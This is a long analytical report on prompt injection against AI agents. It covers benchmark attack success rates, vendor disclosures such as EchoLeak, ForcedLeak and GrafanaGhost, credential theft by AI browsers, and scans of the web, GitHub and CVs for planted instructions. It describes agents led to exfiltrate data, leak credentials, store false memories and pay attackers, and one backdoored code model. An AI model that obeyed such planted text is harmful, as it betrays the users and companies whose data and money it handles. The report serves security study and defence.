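Before the competition, many researchers used AgentDojo, a free test that a team at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The agent gets a legitimate task and comes across hostile text while doing it. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task, regardless of what it then tells the user.

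In January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo to test an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked well in the travel, Slack and banking settings, for which they had not been designed.

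The model was the same for the 11% and 81% results, so a low score on a fixed list of attacks may only mean that the list is old or was written with other models in mind.

CAISI also added more serious goals to the test, including running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and writing personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried them out. Success rates varied widely between goals, which an average does not show. Getting the agent to run the untrusted program succeeded often and was very dangerous, since the program can give the attacker control of the computer. An attack that stole large files succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that a company should still worry about it because the loss would be so large.

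Researchers at the University of Augsburg and Smart Labs AI tested a more familiar office setup, in which an agent can read a company's files and search the web. The agent leaked sensitive data during an ordinary task, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches*. It met all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

### Results for newer models

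Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and two additional ones to test whether they also worked on other models. Of these attacks, 53% succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, which came out too late for the competition, was vulnerable to 16%, a large improvement on its predecessor.

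The replay also showed that attacks tend to work on weaker models than the one they were written for, but seldom on stronger ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who beats the strongest model can therefore beat most of the others with little extra effort.

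Gray Swan has since held more competitions and used them to build new versions of the test. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from July 2026. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the chances were 3.1% and 20.0%.

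By September the test had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The rates for its predecessor, Fable 5, were 0.6% and 6.5%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Nearly all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 happened when it was operating a screen.

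These results are good evidence that newer Claude models resist known attacks better than older ones, because both faced the same attacks, but they are weaker evidence about fresh attacks. Anthropic reports only models that were not targets in the recent competitions, since models tend to score worse on attacks made for them. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that every model in it faced attacks written for other models. CAISI's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that this can make a large difference.

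The size of the test set also affects the results. Claude Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan's test had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Comparing Opus 5's July figure with another model's September figure would therefore be misleading.

The protections around the models also differed. Anthropic left its usual blocking filters on, and in 23% of runs they passed Fable 5.1's work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This doesn't seem to explain the low rate of successful attacks, because the rate was about the same for both models. Other companies' models ran in their publicly available form, possibly with additional protections.

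*FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, lists successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but its results fit the general pattern that new attacks still succeed.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

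Repeating an attack takes little effort, so an attacker may well succeed eventually even if each attempt has only a 0.5% chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.5%, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and needs 139 tries for a better than even chance. At 8.5%, the chance is 59% after 10 tries.

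Several tests have measured repeated attempts directly, so it is possible to check how well this formula works. CAISI repeated five of its attacks 25 times each. Another Gray Swan test, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports, gave attackers up to 100 tries with attacks it rated very strong. The results look like this:

| Model | Source | Success in one try | Number of tries | Expected if independent | Measured |
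|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schneier | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |

The formula's predictions were too high every time, probably because some attacks and tasks are much easier than others. Suppose attacks always succeed on half of the tasks in a test and never on the other half. The average success rate is 50% after one try and still 50% after a hundred, but the formula predicts nearly 100% after a hundred. Real tests are less extreme, but whenever success rates vary like this, using the average in the formula overstates how much repeated attempts help the attacker.

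Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees what went wrong can improve the next attempt, and one who finds something that works can reuse it. In the competition these effects seem to have roughly cancelled out, since successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Successes against a few models did jump suddenly, probably after somebody found an attack that worked in many scenarios. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

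Independence is least plausible when an attacker sends the same message to many people. If 1,000 people's assistants read it and the average success rate is 0.5%, the attacker will average five victims per campaign, whether or not the attempts are independent. That could mean around five victims every time, or 500 victims in one campaign out of a hundred and none in the other 99. Something closer to the second case seems more likely to me, because people who use the same assistant share the same weakness and an attack that works once often works again.

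### Why the rates disagree

This section has reported attack success rates of 0.5%, 2.5%, 4.7% and 63% against Claude Opus 4.5. These can all be correct because they measure different things. The 0.5% rate covers every attempt in the competition. The 2.5% rate covers only attacks that had already beaten at least one model, and the 4.7% rate covers attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong. The 63% rate is for an attacker who has 100 tries.

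The same data can give very different success rates, depending on what is counted. The competition's 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the attempts that participants submitted for judging. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 35% of scenarios. The 35% might be more useful to a company deciding whether to trust its agent with a particular job, and the 0.5% to one that wants to know what a typical hostile email will do.

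The success rates reported from an earlier Gray Swan competition varied even more. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models in March and April 2025, a rate of about 3%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an attack success rate near 100% for all the agents on a test built from the competition's data.

Models' rankings, as well as their attack success rates, can change from one test to another. In OpenAI's own tests of hostile text in material that agents read, the average attack success rates were 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Luna was the safest of the three in those tests but the most vulnerable in Gray Swan's July results, with a rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared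 with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested chat models at Cisco and found that the ranking also changed depending on whether the attacker sent one message or kept the conversation going.

These tests rarely cover attacks that build up over several sessions. Chu surveyed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that measures such attacks, but Chu classified the papers alone and may have missed something. The survey includes an experiment in which attackers placed false entries in an agent's memory with 98.2% success, though placing an entry is only the first step towards harm. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe ended each attempt after one turn, so it could not detect an assistant that stores a false note and acts on it weeks later.

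## Demonstrated data leaks in commercial products

The agents in these tests mostly did simulated jobs with invented data, but security researchers also attack commercial products, usually on their own test accounts. If a planted email or web page makes a product leak data, they normally report the flaw privately to the vendor, allow time for a fix, and then publish an account called a disclosure. A serious flaw may get a number in the CVE list, an international register of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score from 0 to 10. The score reflects how much damage the flaw could do, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone has exploited it.

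### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. In June 2025 Aim Security, an AI security firm, disclosed a flaw that let an outsider steal data from Copilot by sending an employee an email. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the email made Copilot gather secret and personal information from the employee's earlier chats and send it to the attacker's server. Other data may also have been at risk, because TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, OneDrive files, Teams conversations and internal SharePoint documents among the data Copilot can reach.

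Reports called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. It still required the employee to ask Copilot about something the email mentioned, such as the rules on leave of absence. Because that is an ordinary question, training staff to be careful could not have prevented the leak. The attack also bypassed Copilot's filter for detecting prompt injection and its controls on images and links that could carry data out.

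The public database GCVE (2025) contains the official record for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scores its severity at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5. Microsoft's score reflects its judgement that the flaw could affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data, and the US score includes neither effect. As the vendor, Microsoft had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The official description is a single sentence about an attacker disclosing information over a network, and nearly everything else that outsiders know about EchoLeak comes from Aim.

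Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) dates the fix to May 2025, the month before the disclosure. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The official record doesn't include the date of Aim's report or describe the fix, so it doesn't show how long Microsoft took or which of Willison's three conditions the company removed.

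No customer is known to have lost data. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use at the time. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation three days after the disclosure, and its assessment was unchanged in November 2026.

### Two fixes that closed the way out

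Agentforce is Salesforce's system for running AI agents on a company's customer records. The AI security vendor Noma Security found a flaw in Agentforce and named it ForcedLeak. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains that an attacker could submit hostile instructions through the website form where potential customers leave their details, and the agent would follow them later, when an employee was using it normally. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* lists the data at risk as customers' contact details, information on planned sales, internal communications and historical records. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

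All of Willison's conditions were present. The agent had access to private data in the customer records and read untrusted content from the web form. The remaining condition was a way to send data out, which Salesforce had tried to restrict to a list of approved web addresses. But one address on the list had expired, and Hackread reports that anyone could have bought it for $5 and received the stolen data there.

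Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce replied three days later and introduced its main fix on 8 September, six weeks after the report, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The public learned of the flaw on 25 September. Salesforce secured the expired address again and had Agentforce enforce a list of trusted addresses. In a customer notice quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the company describes this enforcement as a control against data leaving "after a successful prompt injection".

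The fix therefore blocked the route for sending data out but left the other two conditions in place. An agent could still follow malicious instructions in a form and, for example, give an employee false information about a customer. The protection also depends on how well Salesforce and its customers maintain the list of approved addresses. Willison warns in *The Summer of Johann* that such a list can fail if it approves a whole hosting service, because an attacker may be able to set up an address there too.

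In April 2026 Noma disclosed a flaw in Grafana, an open-source program that companies use to monitor data from many systems. SiliconANGLE's *‘GrafanaGhost’ vulnerability allowed for silent data exfiltration through AI workflows* (2026) reports that the flaw could have let an attacker use Grafana's AI features to send private data to an outside server. Grafana often holds a company's financial figures, customer records and data on the state of its computer systems.

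GrafanaGhost fits the same analysis. The AI assistant had access to private data, and it read logs (automatic records of activity) in which an attacker could place text. Data could leave through a flaw in how Grafana displayed images. Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* reports that Grafana Labs, the company behind the program, promptly repaired the flaw, although the exact time it took is unclear. Again, the fix removed the ability to send data out, but the assistant still needed to read both the private data and the logs to do its job. By the time of his post, Willison could already describe leaks through images as a classic attack that had affected dozens of systems.

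### The dispute over GrafanaGhost

Noma said the attack needed no approval from the user and left no visible signs. Grafana Labs disagrees. Joe McManus, its head of security, told CyberScoop that the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the malicious instructions, even after the assistant had pointed them out. If so, GrafanaGhost was much less dangerous than EchoLeak, because few people would insist on following instructions their assistant had just warned them about.

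Both companies have an interest in their own version, because Noma sells protection against such attacks and Grafana Labs wants customers to trust its product. They agree that the flaw existed, since Grafana Labs worked with Noma to validate the findings before issuing the fix. McManus's account is more specific, but settling how much the user had to do would require an independent test of the old version.

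McManus also said that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw and that no data had leaked from Grafana Cloud, the company's hosted service. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *GrafanaGhost Exploit Bypasses AI Guardrails for Silent Data Exfiltration* begins by saying that attackers had exploited the flaw to extract companies' data. This probably misreads the demonstration, because Noma reported what an attacker could have done. OECD's *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, repeats the claim that the attack needed no user interaction. Someone who read only these two pages would think that GrafanaGhost was a real theft that required no action by the user.

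### Credentials leaked by AI browsers

An AI browser includes an agent that can read web pages and click on things for the user. The agent can usually act in any account the user is logged in to, so it may have access to far more private data than an assistant built for one company's files.

In June 2026 the security firm LayerX disclosed an attack on six AI browser agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, and the smaller Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a malicious web page got all six to copy login credentials from the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and send them to the attacker. None of the agents treated this as a breach of its rules. The "credentials" were in a harmless text file that LayerX had prepared, but real ones could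 have let an attacker into the company's code.

The theft did not require the user's approval. LayerX mainly recommended that browsers ask for confirmation before an agent reads anything from a logged-in account.

According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies never replied. Anthropic tried to fix it, but LayerX says the attack still worked afterwards. This account is LayerX's, and Mascellino had asked the vendors for comment but had not yet received it.

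Anthropic's product failed even though Claude models did very well in Gray Swan's tests. The two results are compatible because an average attack success rate of 1% doesn't rule out a particular attack that works nearly every time. LayerX needed only one such attack and could keep looking until it found one. Its result is evidence that all six products had a serious weakness, but it gives no basis for ranking them.

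### The four agent disclosures of July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) presents four pieces of research from July 2026 as examples of the same flaw. Only one of them concerns access to users' data through a weakness in a particular commercial product.

Manifold Security found that another extension could start some of the tasks built into Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, including ones that read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. This was possible because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from the user or from a program. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the flaw by going through all 90 script files in the current version, which makes this one of the better-verified disclosures.

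The attack requires the user to have already installed a malicious extension with access to Claude's website. By default, the user must also approve the task before Claude reads anything, but in a mode called "Act without asking", the task runs immediately. Manifold scores the flaw at 7.7 in the default setting and 9.6 in the automatic one. Manifold showed that an outside extension could start the task, but The Hacker News describes no test in which inbox contents reached an attacker, so the demonstration falls short of Aim's with EchoLeak.

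Anthropic had already restricted outside extensions to nine fixed tasks after a disclosure by LayerX in April, so they could no longer give Claude arbitrary instructions. Manifold reported the remaining gap on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day but closed it because it was tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's report. The internal report for that fix was marked as resolved by 9 June, but the relevant code was unchanged on 7 July, eight releases after the version Manifold first tested. On 14 July, 54 days after Manifold's report, there was still no fix or public advisory, although the researchers think one line of code would be enough.

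This flaw is in the software around the model, so it exists whichever Claude model is used, and the improvements that Gray Swan measured in newer models would not have helped. Anthropic took the extension out of beta in late August (GadgetBond, *Claude in Chrome is out of beta*, 2026). In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described research in which malicious extensions could manipulate the Claude extension and four other assistants, in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

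The other July findings matter for different reasons:

- One team showed that a single email could plant a false memory in an AI agent. The Next Web reports that the agent saved the attacker's instructions in more than half of cases without warning the user. This is a loss of integrity rather than a data leak.
- Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep altered a free model so that it wrote code with a hidden security hole. They needed ten training examples, about an hour and less than £75. Since they changed the model itself, this was not prompt manipulation, and no vendor's product leaked anything.
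- PromptArmor studied connectors, the software that links ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack. It reported no attack and no leak.

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* bears on data leaks because it shows how a product can become vulnerable after a company has approved it. It reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors changed between mid-May and the end of June. The Dropbox connector grew from 8 tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could. Another 21 connectors that had been read-only gained tools that could create, edit or delete content, and some of the new tools could communicate with outsiders, for example by email. A company might approve a connector because it cannot send data out, and the connector might gain that ability a few weeks later. Many of the changes were probably harmless, though, and PromptArmor sells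 a service that monitors them.

### Leaks of system prompts

The leaks described so far put users' or customers' data at risk. A system prompt leak exposes the operator's standing instructions, usually because a user's prompts have led the product to repeat them. The user learns how the product works, and the operator bears any loss.

That loss is often small, because most instructions about tone, format and forbidden subjects have little value, and a competitor could guess many of them by using the product for an afternoon. The loss is greater if the prompt contains something customers were never supposed to see. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to offer up to 20% off to anyone who threatens to cancel an order. Once one customer extracts this instruction and posts it online, others who see it can threaten to cancel just to get the discount. If the prompt contains the password to the shop's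 stock database, someone could use it to break into the database.

A leaked system prompt can also help an attacker plan a theft of user data. It may reveal the assistant's tools and the rules meant to restrain it, which an outsider would otherwise have to guess.

Operators can avoid most of the harm from leaked prompts by assuming that customers will read them. A shop, for example, can keep its password in separate software and have its checkout program enforce the discount limit. User data is harder to protect, because an assistant that summarises someone's email has to read it.

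### How long fixes took and whether anyone was harmed

| Disclosure | Data at risk | What the user had to do | Time from report to fix | Known theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Copilot chats, possibly emails and files | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Unclear; fixed in May 2025 | None |
| ForcedLeak | Customer contacts, sales plans, internal communications | Use the agent normally | 42 days | None made public |
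| GrafanaGhost | Financial, customer and system data | Disputed | Prompt, according to Grafana Labs | None, according to Grafana Labs |
| AI browsers | Login credentials | Let the agent use a malicious page while logged in | Unclear; OpenAI's fix worked, Anthropic's reportedly failed | None; LayerX used a test file |
| Claude for Chrome | Gmail, a Google Doc, calendar | Have a malicious extension; approve the task by default | No fix after 54 days | None made public |

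In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that xAI's Grok could leak users' chats and other personal information, and was still doing so two months after the flaw was reported in June. Earlier the same week, another attack had made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password, so fixing EchoLeak in 2025 had not protected Copilot from this type of theft.

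The delays are hard to compare. Microsoft and Salesforce could change their own servers, and Salesforce could stop ForcedLeak without making its agent better at recognising hostile text. Changing how an agent behaves on any web page is harder. That difference doesn't explain the delay with Claude for Chrome if the researchers are right that the fix is simple.

### How far to trust a disclosure

A disclosure is strong evidence that a product had a particular weakness on a particular date, especially if the vendor accepts the finding or somebody else reproduces it. But disclosures are poor evidence of how common such weaknesses are, because researchers have good reason to choose famous products with access to valuable data, and they seldom publish failed attempts. For example, five disclosures about browser assistants and one about a payroll assistant would not show that browser assistants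 are five times as dangerous.

Commercial interests affect how researchers describe their results, and other security companies then repeat the descriptions. On 30 October 2025, seven weeks after Salesforce introduced its fix, Varonis (2025) called ForcedLeak "operational, scalable, and actively exploitable". Varonis limited this claim to systems that handle outside data without proper checks, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that Agentforce was still vulnerable. Official records use more restrained language, although vendors supply much of their content and some flaws are never recorded. The Hacker News found no CVE number for either problem that Manifold reported in Claude for Chrome.

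The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because a real theft could go unnoticed. In an attack like EchoLeak, the employee asks an ordinary question and may see nothing wrong with the answer. Even after Salesforce's fix, The Hacker News passed on advice that customers should search their old form submissions for suspicious instructions.

Microsoft and Salesforce had fixed their flaws before the public descriptions appeared, so a criminal would have had to discover them independently. The descriptions of the Claude for Chrome and Grok flaws came out while both could still be exploited, and anyone who read them could have tried the same attacks.

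## Measurements of manipulated text on the web and in email

Disclosures show that attacks on commercial products can work, but not how many people attempt them. Some attempts are publicly visible, because anyone who wants to reach strangers' assistants has to leave text where those assistants will read it, often on a web page. In April 2026, two teams reported large searches of the web for instructions aimed at AI systems. Both found some, but very few were designed to steal anything.

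### Two searches of the same archive

*AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) both use Common Crawl, a public archive that saves billions of web pages every month. Google searched several monthly editions of 2 to 3 billion pages each. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched about half of the October 2025 edition, which covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

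Each team began with a list of phrases that are common in prompt injections. This method also picks up writing about prompt injection, which uses the same phrases. Google found that most of its matches came from research papers, teaching material and security articles, which also set off false alarms in filters. Google had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject or looked out of place, and then people reviewed the results.

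Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases, which they made by collecting known examples and swapping in alternative words. The search returned 27,860 matches. The team grouped matches that had the same phrase, surroundings and position on the page, so that reviewers could judge each group as a whole. Reviewers inspected a sample of 1,000 groups to learn what harmless matches looked like, opened typical pages in a browser, and went through the remaining unclear cases one by one. The team counted a match only if it worked as an instruction to an automated reader, not as a quotation or explanation.

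The team's one shortcut was to automatically accept matches in HTTP headers, the lines that a web server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display. They reasoned that such a phrase is very unlikely to end up there by accident.

The search confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. An assistant that read 1,000 of the searched pages at random would have a 0.8% chance of finding at least one instance. Real assistants don't read pages at random, and rates were lower on the 10,000 most popular sites, which should reduce the risk in ordinary browsing. But an attacker can make a page rank higher in search results for a particular question.

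Counting pages also exaggerates how many people do this, because the 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 hosts, about one host in 87,000. The operator of a large site can add the same header to thousands of pages.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) gives a higher figure of 13 per million pages, found by dividing all 15,387 instances in the full dataset by the 1.2 billion addresses. The figure of 8 per million is the better estimate, because 3,312 of those instances came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, where Khodayari and colleagues had specifically looked for pages containing the phrases. The higher figure also counts instances rather than pages, and one page can have several.

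### Whether the text is becoming more common

Google doesn't publish a count of pages, so its scan can't be used to check that estimate. The team repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying numbers, readers can't tell whether the rise was from 25 cases to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300. The editions also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

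Much of the text is old. Khodayari and colleagues checked earlier copies of their pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a copy from the relevant date, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures cover only pages that still had the text in October 2025, so they exclude injections that site owners had already removed. When the team loaded the live pages in January 2026, about a third of the instances in the body of a page were gone.

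### Who writes the text and what they want

Site operators place most indirect prompt injections on the open web themselves, although descriptions of the technique usually involve an outsider who plants text on somebody else's page. Operators had placed 80.6% of the instances in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that others publish on a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions.

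Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instances by apparent aim. An instance could have more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than the total:

| Aim | Instances | Hosts | What the author wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Mostly useless output, such as random numbers |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | No reuse of personal details or copyrighted work |
| Identifying AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | A sign that gives the AI system away |
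| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Some change of task, for no obvious reason |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, citations or links |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | System prompts or other secrets |

The researchers count disruption as offensive, but many of the people who write such text may see it as self-defence. The main targets are crawlers and scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to supply AI companies. A site owner who feeds such a program nonsense is spoiling data that the owner never agreed to provide. Only 157 instances contained destructive commands, such as an instruction to delete a database.

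Other site owners are more openly defensive. Text meant to protect personal information appeared on 1,501 hosts, while copyright notices addressed to AI systems were concentrated on 357, probably because larger publishers use them. Some sign-up forms, forums and job applications contain a hidden request for a particular word, which exposes people who let an AI system respond for them. Eighteen hosts had traps that would make an AI agent contact an address where the owner could detect it.

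Website owners can use a standard file called robots.txt to tell machines which pages to leave alone, but AI agents don't always follow it. Hidden instructions, which serve partly as a substitute, count as prompt manipulation, but the user of a scraper is not always an innocent victim.

Google describes a similar mixture without giving the proportions. Some page authors wanted assistants to change their tone as a joke, and others wanted summaries of their pages to include useful context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them, and marketing software seems to have written the text in at least one case. One site had text meant to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading.

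Google also found a small number of crude attempts to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but no significant use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Both scans support the conclusion that attempts at data theft were rare on the public web and mostly amateurish, at least until early 2026.

### How often models follow it

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections from their collection by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials (1.6%).

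Compliance depended heavily on the form in which the model received the page. It averaged 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for the page's code or a structured snapshot, and 0.2% for the server's complete response. The highest rate, 8%, applies only to small models reading plain text; larger and commercial models complied 2.4% to 3.4% of the time on the same text. The researchers' explanation is that converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was invisible to human readers, so the passage looks like ordinary content.

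Part of the improvement is misleading, because some models couldn't handle the longer versions. About 20% of trials with the page's code and 26% with the full response ended in an error. The snapshots are the fairer comparison with plain text, because only 3.5% of those trials failed. Compliance with them was still only 1.1%, so page structure seems to help.

In six trials the model flagged the injected instructions but still followed them, so a warning in the output does not prove that the model resisted the injection.

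These rates are for text that people have published, most of it short, generic and never refined against a particular model. The contestants in Gray Swan's competition worked much harder, so the low rates on the web may be due more to a lack of effort than to the models' resistance to manipulation. The trials also covered only summaries, so they don't show what an agent with access to email or money would have done.

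### What a list of phrases misses

A search for known phrases can miss instructions in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, so Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound.

Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, first searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases. Of the 123 matches left after initial filtering, 116 were false alarms, such as ordinary English or people discussing attacks. So they looked instead for any text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to AI agents, whatever its wording.

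A search of 142.7 million items, mainly bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, found hidden text in 4.9 million. Two rounds of AI classification and a manual review identified 2,281 items with text meant for AI systems. In two thirds of these, projects used the text to coordinate their own agents. Another 345 were defensive, for example telling contributors' agents to leave part of a form for a human. Only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million of the items searched.

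Of the items that reached manual review, the AI classifier had labelled 1,019 as attacks, and the reviewers agreed with 32 of those labels. They found the other 11 attacks among items that the classifier had put in a different category.

These attacks were rarer than the injections on the web but more targeted. Nineteen of them were aimed at projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the tools or output fields of the agent they were meant for, so the attackers must have studied how the project used that agent. The most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal passwords or similar secrets. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use for testing.

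Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models with simulated tools. Four models never complied. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with eight attacks, and small, fast models like it are a natural choice for sorting every new bug report. The researchers found no clear growth in attacks, counting 15 in new bug reports and code changes in June 2026, 11 of them from one account, and 4 in September.

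In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden manipulation in about 1%. More than 90% of the manipulation consisted of invisible additions, such as lists of skills, with no instructions, so a search for suspicious phrases would have missed nearly all of it.

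Explicit instructions therefore appeared in at most about 0.1% of the CVs, but even that could be around a hundred times the rate for web pages. Applicants have a stronger motive than web authors, since they know that software will probably read their CVs and they benefit directly if the trick works. But hidden keywords can also fool simple matching software, and some of the CVs were several years old, so some of this text may not have been written for a language model.

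### Companies that target assistants' memory

In February 2026 Microsoft described "AI Recommendation Poisoning", its name for a form of manipulation that ordinary businesses use for marketing. A website offers a button for an AI summary of the page. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled message. The message requests the summary but also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

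This falls between direct and indirect injection. A third party writes the text, but it reaches the model as the user's own message, which models are trained to follow. If the assistant stores the note in its persistent memory, the company could influence answers weeks later, after the user has forgotten the button.

Microsoft researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software that adds such buttons to a website makes the practice easy to copy, and its promoters advertise it as a way to get more citations from AI systems.

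The finding is good evidence that companies are trying to bias assistants. Microsoft considers the practice widespread, but doesn't report how many links it examined, how many people clicked the buttons, or how often an assistant saved the note. It also didn't measure whether any recommendation changed. It says the effects varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its example of an executive who signs a bad contract on a manipulated assistant's advice is hypothetical.

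### Pages designed to make agents pay

A few web pages try to obtain money directly. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a page disguised as the manual for programming software. The page contains a hidden message to AI agents that they need a $3 licence to fix an error, with the payment directed to the attacker. Zscaler linked the page to a GitHub account with ten projects that led to similar sites.

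Zscaler then built an agent that could make payments, gave it no spending limit and tested it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. No real money was involved. In a second case, a site imitating the cryptocurrency service DeBank was designed to make assistants rank it as the official one. No model that could also see the real site accepted the fake. When the models could see only the fake, GPT-5.4 accepted it in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

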